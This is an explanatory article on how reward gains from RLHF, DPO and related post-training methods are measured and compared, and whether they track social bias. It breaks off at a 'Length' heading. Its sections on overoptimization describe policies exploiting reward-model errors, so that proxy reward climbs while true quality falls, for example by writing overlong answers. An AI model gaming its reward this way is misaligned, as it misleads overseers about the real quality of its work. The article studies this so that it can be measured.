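# Measuring the Reward Gained in Post-Training and Whether It Tracks Bias

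## What is reward, and what do RLHF and DPO do with it?

In language model training, a reward is a single number that rates an answer to a prompt. Developers use rewards in post-training, which turns a network that only continues text into an assistant that answers questions. In the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, a second network learns to predict their choices, and the language model is then trained to give answers that this second network scores highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) has the same goal but does not use the second network. After either kind of training, researchers often measure how much reward the model gained. Some also test whether the gain came with less social bias, such as stereotyping or prejudice against speakers of a dialect. Both results are hard to interpret without knowing what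 the reward measures.

RLHF became famous with ChatGPT and is now one of several stages of post-training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides current post-training into supervised fine-tuning on example answers, preference fine-tuning (which includes RLHF and DPO), and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Verifiable rewards suit tasks such as mathematics, where a program can check the result. Preference fine-tuning has no such check, so its reward is an estimate of what people like.

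### From a prompt to a score

Suppose someone types, "My flatmate never washes up. What should I say to him?" A pretrained model has learned only to predict the next token, a word or piece of a word, in a large body of text. It gives every possible continuation a probability, the product of the probabilities of its tokens, and the most likely continuation may be another complaint about flatmates rather than advice. Lambert gives an example with a prompt about who was president of the United States in 2006. The pretrained Llama 3.1 405B named George W. Bush and then continued with fragments of web text about executive orders and the calendar, while Tülu 3 405B, a post-trained model, answered in two sentences.

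Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on prompts paired with good answers, still by predicting the next token, until it reliably replies in the form of an answer. The result usually serves as the reference model, the fixed point from which researchers later measure drift. Sampled twice on the flatmate prompt, it might produce these:

- Answer A: "Pick a calm moment, tell him it bothers you, and suggest taking turns."
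- Answer B: "Tell him he's a slob and stop cooking for him."

A human labeler reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The record holds only the prompt, the chosen answer and the rejected one, because the labeler doesn't score the answers and usually doesn't give a reason. InstructGPT, OpenAI's 2022 model that set the pattern for RLHF, used about 33,000 prompts at this stage, according to Lambert.

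A reward model turns such choices into scores. It is usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with a small extra layer that outputs one number for a prompt and answer together. Getting from choices to numbers takes an assumption about how people choose, and the standard one is the Bradley-Terry model. Write r(x, A) for the reward of answer A to prompt x. Then

P(A preferred to B) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

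The logistic function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) derives the formula from a simple model of choice in which each answer has a fixed worth, random noise affects how a person judges each one, and the person picks the answer they judge higher. The logistic formula results if the noise follows a Gumbel distribution, which has a bell-like curve.

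If the reward model gives A a score of 2.0 and B a score of 0.5, the gap is 1.5. σ(1.5) is about 0.82, so the model predicts that 82 people in 100 would choose A. Training adjusts the reward model to minimise −log σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)), averaged over the dataset. The loss on this pair is 0.20 if the labeler picked A and 1.70 if the labeler picked B, so confident wrong predictions produce the largest losses.

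The formula uses only the gap between the two scores, so scores of 102.0 and 100.5 would predict the same 82 per cent. The constant added to the scores can even differ from prompt to prompt, because labelers only compare answers to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) prove in *Direct Preference Optimization* that adding any function of the prompt, f(x), to every reward leaves all predicted preferences unchanged. Statisticians call such a quantity unidentified, and *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry Model* (2026) notes that fixing its value requires an extra constraint, such as making the scores average to zero.

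So a reward has no natural zero, and a negative average doesn't mean the answers are bad. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) also warns against misreading a single score as the probability that an answer is correct. Two language models' average rewards can still be compared if both models answer the same prompts and the same reward model scores them, because the unknown constants add equally to both averages and cancel when one is subtracted from the other.

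The Bradley-Terry model also greatly simplifies human preferences. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists its main limits: it doesn't allow ties, it assumes that anyone who ranks A above B and B above C will rank A above C, and it combines helpfulness, safety and accuracy into one number. The last limit matters most for work on bias, because a gain on one quality can mask a loss on another.

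### The objective, and its exact solution

With a reward model in hand, the developer trains the language model itself. In this role it goes by the name of policy: a probability distribution π(y|x) over answers y to a prompt x. Training seeks the policy that maximises

expected reward − β × KL(π ‖ π₀),

where π₀ is the reference model. The second term is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy's distribution has moved from the reference model's:

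KL(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y|x) log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ), summed over all answers y.

The KL divergence is zero when the policy and the reference model have the same distribution, and it grows as the policy puts weight on answers that the reference model would rarely give. The coefficient β (beta) sets how strongly the training objective penalizes this divergence. Rafailov and colleagues say the penalty is needed because the reward model is accurate only near the kind of text it was trained on, and because an unrestrained policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) adds that the text loses coherence without the penalty.

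The objective has an exact solution:

π(y|x) = π₀(y|x) × exp( r(x, y) / β ) / Z(x).

Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities sum to one. If we call the right-hand side q, the objective equals −β × KL(π ‖ q) + β log Z(x). The last term doesn't depend on the policy, and a KL divergence is never below zero, so the objective is highest when π equals q.

The ideal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward. Suppose A and B are the only possible answers to the flatmate prompt, and the reference model gives the rude one, B, four times out of five. With the earlier rewards (2.0 and 0.5), the ideal policy depends on beta as follows.

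| Beta | Probability of answer A | Expected reward | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.20 | 0.80 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.53 | 1.29 | 0.26 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 1.75 | 0.93 |
| 0.1 | above 0.999 | 2.00 | 1.61 |

A smaller beta lets the policy gain more reward but also drift further from the reference model. A reward figure is therefore hard to judge on its own, since one method may score higher than another only because its developer chose a looser penalty. Adding the per-prompt constant f(x) to every reward doesn't change the optimal policy, because it multiplies the numerator and Z(x) by the same factor.

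The solution can't be used directly to write answers, because Z(x) is a sum over every possible text. RLHF therefore approximates the solution by trial and error, using reinforcement learning. DPO gets around the problem without reinforcement learning.

### How DPO removes the reward model

Rafailov and colleagues read the solution backwards. If a reward determines an optimal policy, then a policy determines the reward for which it would be optimal. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

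r(x, y) = β log( π(y|x) / π₀(y|x) ) + β log Z(x).

The troublesome Z(x) depends only on the prompt. Subtract the reward of the rejected answer from that of the chosen one and it cancels. Put the difference into the Bradley-Terry loss, and the result is the DPO loss:

−log σ( β log( π(chosen|x) / π₀(chosen|x) ) − β log( π(rejected|x) / π₀(rejected|x) ) ).

Every quantity in it is a probability that the policy or the reference model can compute for a text already in the dataset. The expression β log(π/π₀) is the implicit reward, which some researchers also use on its own to score texts. The numbers in the table match the algebra. At beta 0.5, A's probability rises from 0.2 to 0.834 and B's falls from 0.8 to 0.166. Multiplying the difference between the two log-ratios by beta gives 1.5, which is the gap between the original rewards.

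At the start of training, the policy and reference model are identical, so the implicit reward gap is zero and the loss is 0.69. Each step then makes the chosen answer more likely and the rejected answer less likely, with larger updates for pairs that the implicit reward still ranks wrongly. Rafailov and colleagues found that the model could degenerate without this weighting.

DPO and RLHF therefore share an objective and, in theory, an optimum. This equivalence assumes that the policy can represent any distribution and that the preference data is sufficient to determine the reward. Real training runs meet neither condition, so experiments are needed to find out which method gains more reward.

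### PPO, RLOO and ORPO

Proximal policy optimization (PPO) is the classic algorithm for the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. The current policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a critic network estimates for each token how much better or worse the outcome was than expected. A clipping rule then limits how far one update can move the policy. Ahmadian and colleagues point out that PPO can require holding four models in memory at once. In their runs, the clipping rule took effect less than 5 per cent of the time.

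REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) was proposed as a simpler alternative to algorithms that need a critic. The policy generates several answers to the same prompt, and the algorithm compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. It then raises the probability of the answers that score above that average. RLOO treats each whole answer as a single action.

Odds ratio preference optimization (ORPO) departs further from RLHF because it trains in a single stage, with no reference model and therefore no KL penalty. Hong, Lee and Thorne (2024), in *ORPO*, found that supervised fine-tuning on chosen answers alone also made the rejected ones more likely. They therefore added a penalty to the fine-tuning loss that grows as the odds of the rejected answer rise relative to those of the chosen one.

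| Method | Reward model in training | Fresh samples in training | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | yes | yes | yes |
| RLOO | yes | yes | yes |
| DPO | no | no | yes |
| ORPO | no | no | no |

PPO and RLOO score fresh samples throughout training, so they produce a running record of reward. A DPO or ORPO run trains on stored pairs and can finish without the model generating any answers. The loss on those pairs will have fallen, but the researcher has to sample from the model afterwards to find out whether a reward model now scores its answers more highly.

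### Reward, quality and bias are separate questions

Researchers studying a trained model may want to know whether training raised the score it optimized, whether the answers got better, or whether some bias changed. Papers often use one of these as a proxy for another.

Rafailov and colleagues distinguished reward from the quality of a model's output. In one experiment, models wrote film reviews with positive sentiment, and a sentiment classifier defined success, so the reward directly measured whether they met the goal. Summaries of Reddit posts had no such measure, so the researchers asked GPT-4 to compare each model's summaries with human-written ones. DPO's summaries won about 61 per cent of the time and PPO's 57 per cent at best. However, when given a simple instruction, GPT-4 chose longer and more repetitive summaries than people did.

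A reward model can learn such tastes from its labelers. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows that a consistent preference for familiar formats or concise answers fits the Bradley-Terry model perfectly, even though it is a habit rather than a considered judgement. It also shows that this habit can reverse the ranking that careful reading would give. Reward can then rise without the answers improving.

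Whether preference training changes a given bias depends on whether the reward varies with it. The labeler who preferred the polite advice about the washing-up expressed no view on how the model should treat people who write in African American English, so a reward model could learn that preference perfectly without learning anything about dialect. The optimal policy is the reference model reweighted by reward, so two answers with equal reward keep the relative odds they had before training.

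A researcher who studies bias therefore has to establish first whether training raised the model's reward. Suppose that the model's bias is the same before and after training. If its reward went up, the training worked but left the bias unchanged, which is a finding about preference training, or at least about that dataset. If its reward stayed flat, the run may have failed, and the unchanged bias is unsurprising. If bias changes without any gain in reward, the change may come from the style of the training text or from drift, and the researcher cannot attribute it to the preferences.

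In *Aligning to What?*, Barnhart, Akbarian Bafghi and colleagues (2025) trained Llama 3 8B with DPO, ORPO and RLOO on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They concluded that none of the three methods meaningfully changed the model's covert bias, meaning bias triggered by dialect without any mention of race. As a "sanity check", they scored 1,000 answers from each model with two public reward models, ArmoRM and OffsetBias.

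| Model | ArmoRM | OffsetBias |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 0.062 | −6.837 |
| with DPO | 0.071 | −6.324 |
| with ORPO | 0.062 | −7.004 |
| with RLOO | 0.064 | −7.098 |

Only DPO gained on both scorers. ORPO stayed flat on one and fell on the other. The paper identifies the reward model used to train RLOO as OffsetBias in the main text but as ArmoRM in an appendix footnote. If it was OffsetBias, the score that RLOO was meant to raise fell. If it was ArmoRM, the score rose by 0.002, with no margin of error to show whether that is more than noise. The DPO result is therefore decent evidence that a bias can persist through a real but modest gain in reward. The check doesn't establish whether ORPO or RLOO training had much effect.

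## How is a trained model's reward measured?

Researchers usually measure reward by having each model answer a list of prompts and averaging the scores that a reward model gives the answers. This average, the model's sampled reward, is an estimate of the expected reward in the training objective. The expected reward covers every answer the model might give, while a test includes only one or a few answers to each of perhaps a thousand prompts.

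1. Fix the test prompts in advance, and leave out any that the models saw in training.
2. Have every model answer every prompt with the same sampling settings and the same length limit. Include a baseline, normally the reference model.
3. Score all the answers with one reward model.
4. For each prompt, subtract the baseline's score from the trained model's score.
5. Average these differences and report the average with an interval.

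In symbols, if the trained model answers prompt x with y and the baseline answers it with y₀, the difference for that prompt is

d = r(x, y) − r(x, y₀),

and the estimated gain is the mean of d over the n prompts. The reward curve in a training log is a poor substitute. It comes from training prompts, and some logs plot the score after subtracting the KL penalty, which is a different quantity.

### Offsets and scales

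All the models have to answer the same prompts because the reward for each prompt includes its own arbitrary constant. Suppose a reward model gives answers about flatmates scores near 2 and answers about tax scores near −3. Model M scores 2.0 on flatmates and −3.0 on tax, and model N is better on both, with 2.5 and −2.5. If 80 per cent of M's test prompts concern flatmates and 80 per cent of N's concern tax, M averages 1.0 and N averages −1.5, so the worse model appears to lead by 2.5 points. For this reason, Wu, Zhu and colleagues (2023), in *Pairwise Proximal Policy Optimization*, advise against ever comparing answers to different prompts. The same error can occur when one model fails to answer some prompts and the researcher drops those prompts for that model only.

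Gains measured by different reward models are also hard to compare because the models use different units. In the check by Barnhart and colleagues, DPO gained 0.009 on ArmoRM and 0.513 on OffsetBias. The second gain is more than fifty times the first but may not be the larger improvement. The Bradley-Terry formula in principle gives reward models a common unit, because a given gap in scores always predicts the same preference rate. But reward models trained on different data give different gaps to the same pair of responses, and some don't produce Bradley-Terry scores at all.

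One remedy is to divide the gain by the typical standard deviation of scores among the reference model's own answers to a single prompt. If that deviation were 0.02 on ArmoRM and 2.5 on OffsetBias (invented figures), the gains would become 0.45 and 0.21 standard deviations, so the gain on ArmoRM would be larger. The answers must share a prompt because the spread across prompts also includes the arbitrary constants. Rafailov and colleagues mention an older convention of shifting rewards to average zero for every prompt, which removes the constants but does not change the scale. Even after standardising, two reward models may reward different qualities.

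### How precise is the average?

Suppose a researcher tests 1,000 prompts and finds a mean paired difference of 0.5, with a standard deviation of 4 across prompts. The standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of prompts:

4 / √1000 ≈ 0.13.

A 95 per cent interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the mean, so it runs from about 0.25 to 0.75. The trained model very probably scores higher than the baseline, but the gain is uncertain by a factor of three.

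Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this paired calculation whenever two models answer the same questions. The alternative is to compute a standard error for each model's average and combine the two. If each model's scores had a standard deviation of 5, the combined standard error would be 0.22 and the interval would run from 0.06 to 0.94. This method would need about 3,100 prompts to match the precision of the paired calculation. Pairing helps most when both models tend to score high and low on the same prompts. It suits reward scores well because each prompt's constant cancels.

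A model's measured reward depends partly on chance, because both the choice of prompts and the model's answer to each prompt can vary. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) calls these two sources of variation data noise and prediction noise. Averaging several answers per prompt reduces only the prediction noise. In an example of Miller's with right-or-wrong scores, two answers per question cut the variance by a third and four cut it by half, but no number of answers could cut it by more than two thirds. If enough suitable prompts are available, 2,000 prompts answered once give a narrower confidence interval than 1,000 answered twice.

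Treating those repeated answers as separate prompts, or ignoring other links between prompts, would make the interval too narrow. Turns from the same conversation are linked, and so are versions of a question in different dialects, a common design in bias research. On DROP, a reading test with many questions per passage, Miller found that the standard error tripled after accounting for the links between questions on the same passage. Such mistakes may be common. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites a 2026 study by Messing in which the standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines were 40 to 60 per cent too small. If the 0.13 above were half its proper size, the corrected interval would only just exclude zero.

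Comparing several methods also raises the risk of a false alarm. Four models make six pairs, and six independent tests at the 5 per cent level would produce at least one false alarm about a quarter of the time. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (Mandujano Reyes, 2026) extends Miller's paired analysis to any number of models and recommends combining it with a correction for multiple comparisons.

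### Why one training run is not enough

The interval from 0.25 to 0.75 compares two fixed sets of weights, so it indicates whether this trained model outscores this baseline. A claim that DPO as a method raises reward must also account for variation between training runs, because a second DPO run on the same data would produce a somewhat different model. The random seed alone can change the order of the training examples and some of the starting weights.

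Testing on more prompts cannot reveal how much results vary between training runs. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) reports that when one training recipe was repeated with only the seed changed, the variation between runs was roughly twice as large as the error bar researchers usually quote. This variation also differs between methods. In *Learning Where It Matters* (2026), three runs of SimPO, a relative of DPO that needs no reference model, had an average win rate of 33.8 per cent on a chatbot benchmark, with a standard deviation of 1.4 points. GAPO, the paper's proposed method, averaged 38.2 per cent, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points.

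The remedy is to repeat the training and treat each run's gain as one observation. If three runs gain 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, the mean is still 0.5, but the standard error is now 0.17, and with only three observations the multiplier for a 95 per cent interval rises from 1.96 to 4.3. The interval runs from −0.25 to 1.25, so the researcher can no longer rule out that the method does nothing. Pairing helps here too. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reports five seeds and compares each DPO model with the supervised model from the same seed. One quality score rose by 0.089 on average, and the standard deviation of the five gains was only 0.010. Such consistent gains across seeds are much stronger evidence for a training method than a narrow interval around a single run.

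### Average reward or win rate?

Some researchers report a win rate instead of an average. This is the share of prompts on which the same reward model scores one model's answer above the other's, with ties counted as half. It depends only on which answer scores higher, so the scores don't need to be standardised.

Average reward and win rate can disagree. Suppose model A's reward is 0.2 higher than model B's on 70 of 100 prompts and 1.0 lower on the other 30. A's win rate is 70 per cent, but its average reward is 0.16 lower than B's. A few very bad answers can lower the average while barely changing the win rate. A win rate near 100 per cent also has little room to rise, even if reward keeps increasing. The average is closer to what RLHF optimises, so it is the better check on whether training worked. The win rate is a useful second figure because a large disagreement means that a minority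 of prompts is having a large effect on the average.

Wu and colleagues report results in which average reward and win rate disagree mildly. They compared P3O, their own reinforcement-learning method, with online DPO, in which the model writes new pairs of answers during training and a reward model labels them. Online DPO had the higher average reward, −0.298 against −0.302, but won only 49.5 per cent of comparisons with P3O under the same reward model. Both gaps are tiny. Even with 1,000 prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of 1.6 percentage points, so the methods tied on reward.

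### Estimating how far the model has moved

Online DPO drifted further from the reference model than P3O did, with a KL divergence of 12.0 compared with 9.8. These values are estimates because computing the exact KL divergence would require summing over every possible text.

The standard estimate of KL divergence uses answers sampled from the trained policy. For each answer, the researcher subtracts the log of its probability under the reference model from the log of its probability under the policy, then averages these differences across answers. Each difference is calculated as a sum over tokens. If the policy gave the tokens of a three-token answer probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.9, and the reference model gave them 0.25, 0.8 and 0.3, the tokens would contribute log 2, zero and log 3, which add up to 1.79. Longer answers have more terms to add, so a KL figure should be reported with the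 average answer length or a per-token figure.

This estimate is correct on average but noisy. Some sampled answers are more likely under the reference model than under the policy, so the estimate can be negative, although a true KL divergence never is. *Better Estimation of the KL Divergence Between Language Models* (Amini, Vieira and Cotterell, 2025) proposes a less noisy estimate, which sums the exact KL divergence between the two models' next-token distributions at each position in a sampled answer. It is never negative, and its variance is never higher than that of the simple estimate.

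They tested the simple and new estimators on a GPT-2 model that DPO had trained to write positive film reviews. The KL divergence was 6.76. With one sampled answer per prompt, the simple estimator had a standard deviation of 0.16 and the new one 0.11. A popular alternative, which adds a correction term to keep every estimate positive, did far worse, averaging 6.28 with a standard deviation of 2.54. The simple estimator is therefore good enough for measuring a finished model if the researcher samples plenty of answers. The choice matters more during training. Across five RLHF runs, the simple estimator led to widely varying rewards and KL divergences, while the new one gave consistently high rewards at moderate KL.

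The KL coefficient, beta, can't replace a measurement of drift, because two runs with the same beta can be restrained very differently. *A Comedy of Estimators* (2025) shows that the effect of the penalty depends on where the code applies it. Subtracting the simple KL estimate from the reward pushes the model towards the reference model, as intended. If the code adds the same estimate to the loss and differentiates it, the push averages out to zero.

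### Comparing rewards at equal KL

Researchers plot reward against KL divergence because loosening the KL penalty can by itself raise the reward. In *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) describe such curves as the usual way to compare methods.

An invented example shows how a single point can mislead.

| KL divergence | Reward, method A | Reward, method B |
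|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.0 | 1.3 |
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 20 | 1.8 | no run |

If each developer publishes only its highest-scoring model, A leads by 1.8 to 1.6, but only because its model drifted twice as far from the starting model. At an equal KL divergence of 10, A trails by 1.4 to 1.6.

The comparison of P3O with online DPO follows this pattern. On dialogue data, online DPO's best model had slightly higher reward, but P3O had more reward at equal KL. On a summarisation task, online DPO needed about 25 per cent more KL to reach the same reward as P3O. When Wu and colleagues used GPT-4 to judge helpfulness, it preferred online DPO's answers to P3O's only 45.4 per cent of the time, so the extra drift may have hurt quality in a way that the reward did not reflect. The learning rate may also have contributed, since they tuned it for PPO and reused it for P3O and online DPO.

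There are two common ways to draw a curve of reward against KL. One is to test a model repeatedly during training, as Wu and colleagues did every 500 steps, which takes less compute because one run supplies many points. The other is to train a separate model for each of several values of beta. Amini and colleagues trained 18 models with each of their two KL estimators, at betas between 0.01 and 0.1, and then found the Pareto front, which is the set of models for which no other model had both more reward and less KL. Models trained with their new estimator made up 76 per cent of the front. Rafailov and colleagues plotted reward against KL for DPO and PPO in their film-review experiment. The vertical axis can also show a win rate. *KL Penalty Control via Perturbation for Direct Preference Optimization* by Lee, Han and colleagues (2025) uses the share of answers that PairRM, a model that compares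 answers in pairs, preferred to the chosen answers in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data.

Comparing two methods at equal KL is a fair way to judge how efficiently they gain reward, but KL doesn't measure harm. A harmless change of phrasing and a damaging change of content give the same KL if they shift the probabilities equally. Someone choosing a model to use may reasonably accept a higher KL for better answers.

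### Best-of-n as a yardstick

Best-of-n sampling gives these curves a useful benchmark. It involves no training: the reference model writes n answers to a prompt, and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. The selected answers follow a new distribution, whose KL divergence from the reference model is at most

log n − (n − 1)/n.

The selected answer beats a single ordinary answer from the reference model at most n/(n + 1) of the time when the same reward model scores both.

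| n | KL divergence, at most | Win rate, at most |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.19 | 67% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 80% |
| 16 | 1.84 | 94% |
| 64 | 3.17 | 98% |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 99.9% |

Beirami and colleagues proved that the KL formula for best-of-n, which many papers had treated as exact, is only an upper bound. In a simple case where a model has just two possible answers and gives each half the time, the true KL divergence can never exceed log 2, or about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n rises. Long free-form answers are usually each very unlikely, so the formula is close to exact for them when n is modest. Because the formula can only overstate the drift of best-of-n, a trained model that falls below the plotted best-of-n curve would also fall below the true one.

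Best-of-n is a demanding benchmark. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (2024) proves that, under simplifying assumptions, it approaches the optimal policy for a given KL divergence as answers grow long. It is also impractical at large divergences, since by the formula, reaching P3O's KL divergence of 9.8 would take about 50,000 answers per prompt. A training method that moves that far from the reference model and still wins only 80 per cent of comparisons uses its divergence inefficiently, because choosing the best of four answers can come close to that rate at a KL divergence below 0.7.

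### What distorts the average

Sampling temperature can change the measured gain substantially. It controls how strongly a model favours its most likely tokens. At 1 the model samples from its learned probabilities, and at 0 it always takes the most likely token. In the earlier flatmate example, the reference model gave the polite answer 20 per cent of the time and the policy trained with a beta of 1 gave it 53 per cent of the time. Sampling from those probabilities gives a gain of 0.49. If both models instead always gave their most likely answer, the reference model would always be rude, the policy would always be polite, and the gain would triple to 1.5. If the policy's probability of being polite were only 49 per cent, it would also always be rude, and the same test would show no gain. Miller advises against lowering the temperature just to reduce noise, because this can shift the average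 score. A KL estimate must also use the same temperature for sampling answers and for computing their probabilities.

A limit on answer length can distort the reward comparison when one model writes longer answers than the other. The limit cuts off more of that model's answers, and a reward model may give a low or erratic score to an answer that stops mid-sentence. In Wu and colleagues' tests, the reference model averaged 113 tokens per answer and P3O averaged 80. A 100-token limit would have cut off many more of the reference model's answers and inflated P3O's gain. Reporting the share of truncated answers for each model lets readers check for this problem.

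Chat templates can make the gain from preference training look larger than it is. They put special markers around each turn of a conversation, and a pretrained base model may never have seen these markers. Given a prompt in this format, it may continue with stray markers or write the user's next message. Using the base model as the baseline therefore credits preference training with an improvement that came from learning the format during supervised fine-tuning. The supervised model is the better baseline. Researchers can still include the base model by giving it the prompts as plain text, but they should treat its score as a rough guide because its input differs from the supervised model's. The reward model also needs its input in the format it was trained on.

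Testing a trained model on prompts from its training data inflates its measured reward. DPO has directly raised the probability of the chosen answers to those prompts, and PPO has trained the model on its own set of prompts, so the gains from either method may not carry over to new questions. The test set may also contain near-duplicates of training prompts, which a search for exact matches will miss.

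### An example: KLQ against PPO

*KL-Regularised Q-Learning* (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025) follows most of this procedure in an experiment comparing PPO with a new method, KLQ. KLQ trains the model to predict the future reward of each possible next token, minus the KL penalty. It computes the policy from those predictions with the same formula that links reward and optimal policy in DPO.

Brown and colleagues used two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and answering in a dialogue. Both methods started from the same supervised versions of Pythia-1B, a small open model, and used the same reward model within each task. A standard run covered 75,000 sampled answers and took about five hours on four graphics processors. During training, the code subtracted a fixed penalty from the score of any answer that reached the length limit. They varied the KL coefficient and plotted each final model's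 reward against its KL divergence on prompts held out from training.

The two curves were nearly the same on both tasks, and the differences looked like noise. Reward should rise steadily with KL if the runs are reliable, but it did not. PPO may have had a slight advantage because the default settings came from a library that had tuned them for PPO.

The results were less even when GPT-4o mini judged the two methods' answers to 32 held-out prompts per task. KLQ won more often at every KL coefficient tested. The judge saw each pair of answers in both orders to cancel any preference for the one shown first, but this doesn't add independent observations. Each win rate therefore rests on 32 observations and has a standard error of up to 9 percentage points. The experiment also used the same prompts for every coefficient, so a few that favored KLQ could have shifted all the results together. Brown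 and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the computing power for many repeat runs. Their experiment gives no good reason to think either method gains more reward at equal KL, and it leaves open whether KLQ's answers are better in some way the reward models failed to score.

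## Which reward model should do the scoring?

A researcher can score a trained model's answers with the reward model used to train it, a different reward model, a language model judge, or human votes. The choice can change whether the model appears to have improved.

The training reward model is the easiest one to score with. But RLHF pushes the policy towards whatever this model scores highly, including its mistakes, so a higher score shows only that the optimisation worked. *R-Align* (2026) compares two language models used as reward models, Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B, which had similar accuracy on standard benchmarks. Each was used to train a Qwen3-8B policy, and training reward rose steadily in both runs. On tests of general ability, science, code and instruction following, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, while the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse.

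| Scorer | What a higher score shows | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Training reward model | The optimisation worked | The policy may have learned to exploit its errors |
| Held-out reward model | The gain carries over to a scorer that played no part in training | Reward models often share errors |
| Language-model judge | The answers win under written instructions | It may favour length and style, as reward models do |
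| People | Voters like the answers more | Votes are expensive, noisy and open to the influence of style |

### Overoptimization

Overoptimization is the stage at which the training reward keeps rising while true quality levels off or falls. Charting it requires measuring true quality at many points during training, and human labels are too expensive for that. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) replaced human labellers with a 6-billion-parameter reward model, which they called the gold model. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and used 90,000 of these to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised GPT-3 policies against each proxy, using best-of-n or PPO, and scored the results with the gold model.

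The gold reward first rose and then fell, while the proxy reward kept climbing. Gao and colleagues wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence from the initial policy and found that two formulas fitted the gain in gold reward:

best-of-n: R = d (α − β d)

reinforcement learning: R = d (α − β log d)

Here α and β are fitted constants, and this β is not the KL coefficient. A larger α means a faster initial rise, and a larger β means the gains run out sooner. For best-of-n, the peak comes at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2 (invented figures), the gold reward would peak at 1.25 when the KL divergence was 6.25, and the gain would be gone when it reached 25. For reinforcement learning, the peak comes at d = exp(α/β − 1). Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it then predicted the results for values up to 60,000.

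Larger proxies and more preference data raised the peak. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. Policy size had less effect, since policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Noise explains part of the gap between proxy and gold reward. Suppose the proxy score is the true reward plus independent random error. Selecting high scores then also favors answers whose error happens to be positive, and if the true reward and the error have equal variance, only half of any gain in the proxy score is real. Such noise would slow the rise in gold reward but not reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the fall in gold reward mainly to answers unlike those in the proxy's training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in that data, the proxy may learn to reward length without limit, and the policy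 will eventually write answers that are far too long.

Gao and colleagues found that adding a KL penalty produced more proxy reward at a given KL divergence but no measurable improvement in gold reward. In effect, the penalty was equivalent to stopping the training early. Comparing the runs by training reward at equal KL would therefore have shown an improvement that was absent from the gold reward. They caution that this result may depend on their training settings. They also found that PPO used far more KL than best-of-n, so they advise against using KL to compare how hard two different methods have optimised.

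The experiment leaves out the errors that human labelers make, such as choosing an answer that only looks right. Its basic pattern has also appeared in other settings, including DPO-type methods, which have no separate reward model.

### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no simple rule for how the gold reward depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. In their account, the best achievable gain in true reward grows roughly as

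√( min{ K, log M } ),

where K is the KL divergence allowed and M is the number of comparisons in the training data.

The argument treats alignment as choosing from a large pool of answers whose true rewards follow a bell curve. The best of n random draws from a bell curve lies about √(2 log n) standard deviations above the average. Picking that draw uses a KL divergence of a little under log n, so a KL budget of K allows a gain of at most √(2K) standard deviations. The data sets a separate limit. M comparisons cover at most 2M different answers and provide no evidence about the others, so the model can do no better than pick the best of the answers compared, which limits the gain to about √(2 log M) standard deviations. The exact bound uses log(1 + 2pM), where p is the share of answers in the pool that suit a given prompt.

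The KL budget should therefore grow with the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A smaller budget wastes data, and a larger one risks overoptimization. The formula also implies that extra data brings rapidly diminishing returns, since √log M grows by only 40 per cent between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

Aouad and colleagues tested the rule with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and Qwen3 proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They trained the proxies on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons and recorded the highest gold reward each reached on 128 new prompts, using best-of-n with n up to 8,192. A straight line in √log M explained 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in that reward. In a second set of runs, random noise changed about a third of the labels, and the line still explained about 95 to 96 per cent.

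This is strong evidence that the returns to data flatten, but weaker evidence for the exact shape of the curve. For the smallest proxy, a line in log M fitted almost as well as one in √log M, and with noisy labels it fitted slightly better. The experiments also involved no policy training, only best-of-n and a reweighting of sampled answers that imitates the ideal result of RLHF. Results may differ with human labels or in real training runs.

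Outside such experiments there is no gold model. A held-out reward model takes its place, but it is only another estimate of what people prefer. If it was trained on the same data as the training reward model, it probably has many of the same faults. When the policy exploits a shared fault, both scores rise, and the increase looks like a real improvement. Gao and colleagues mention the correlation between reward models as one reason their results might not transfer to the real world.

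### Length

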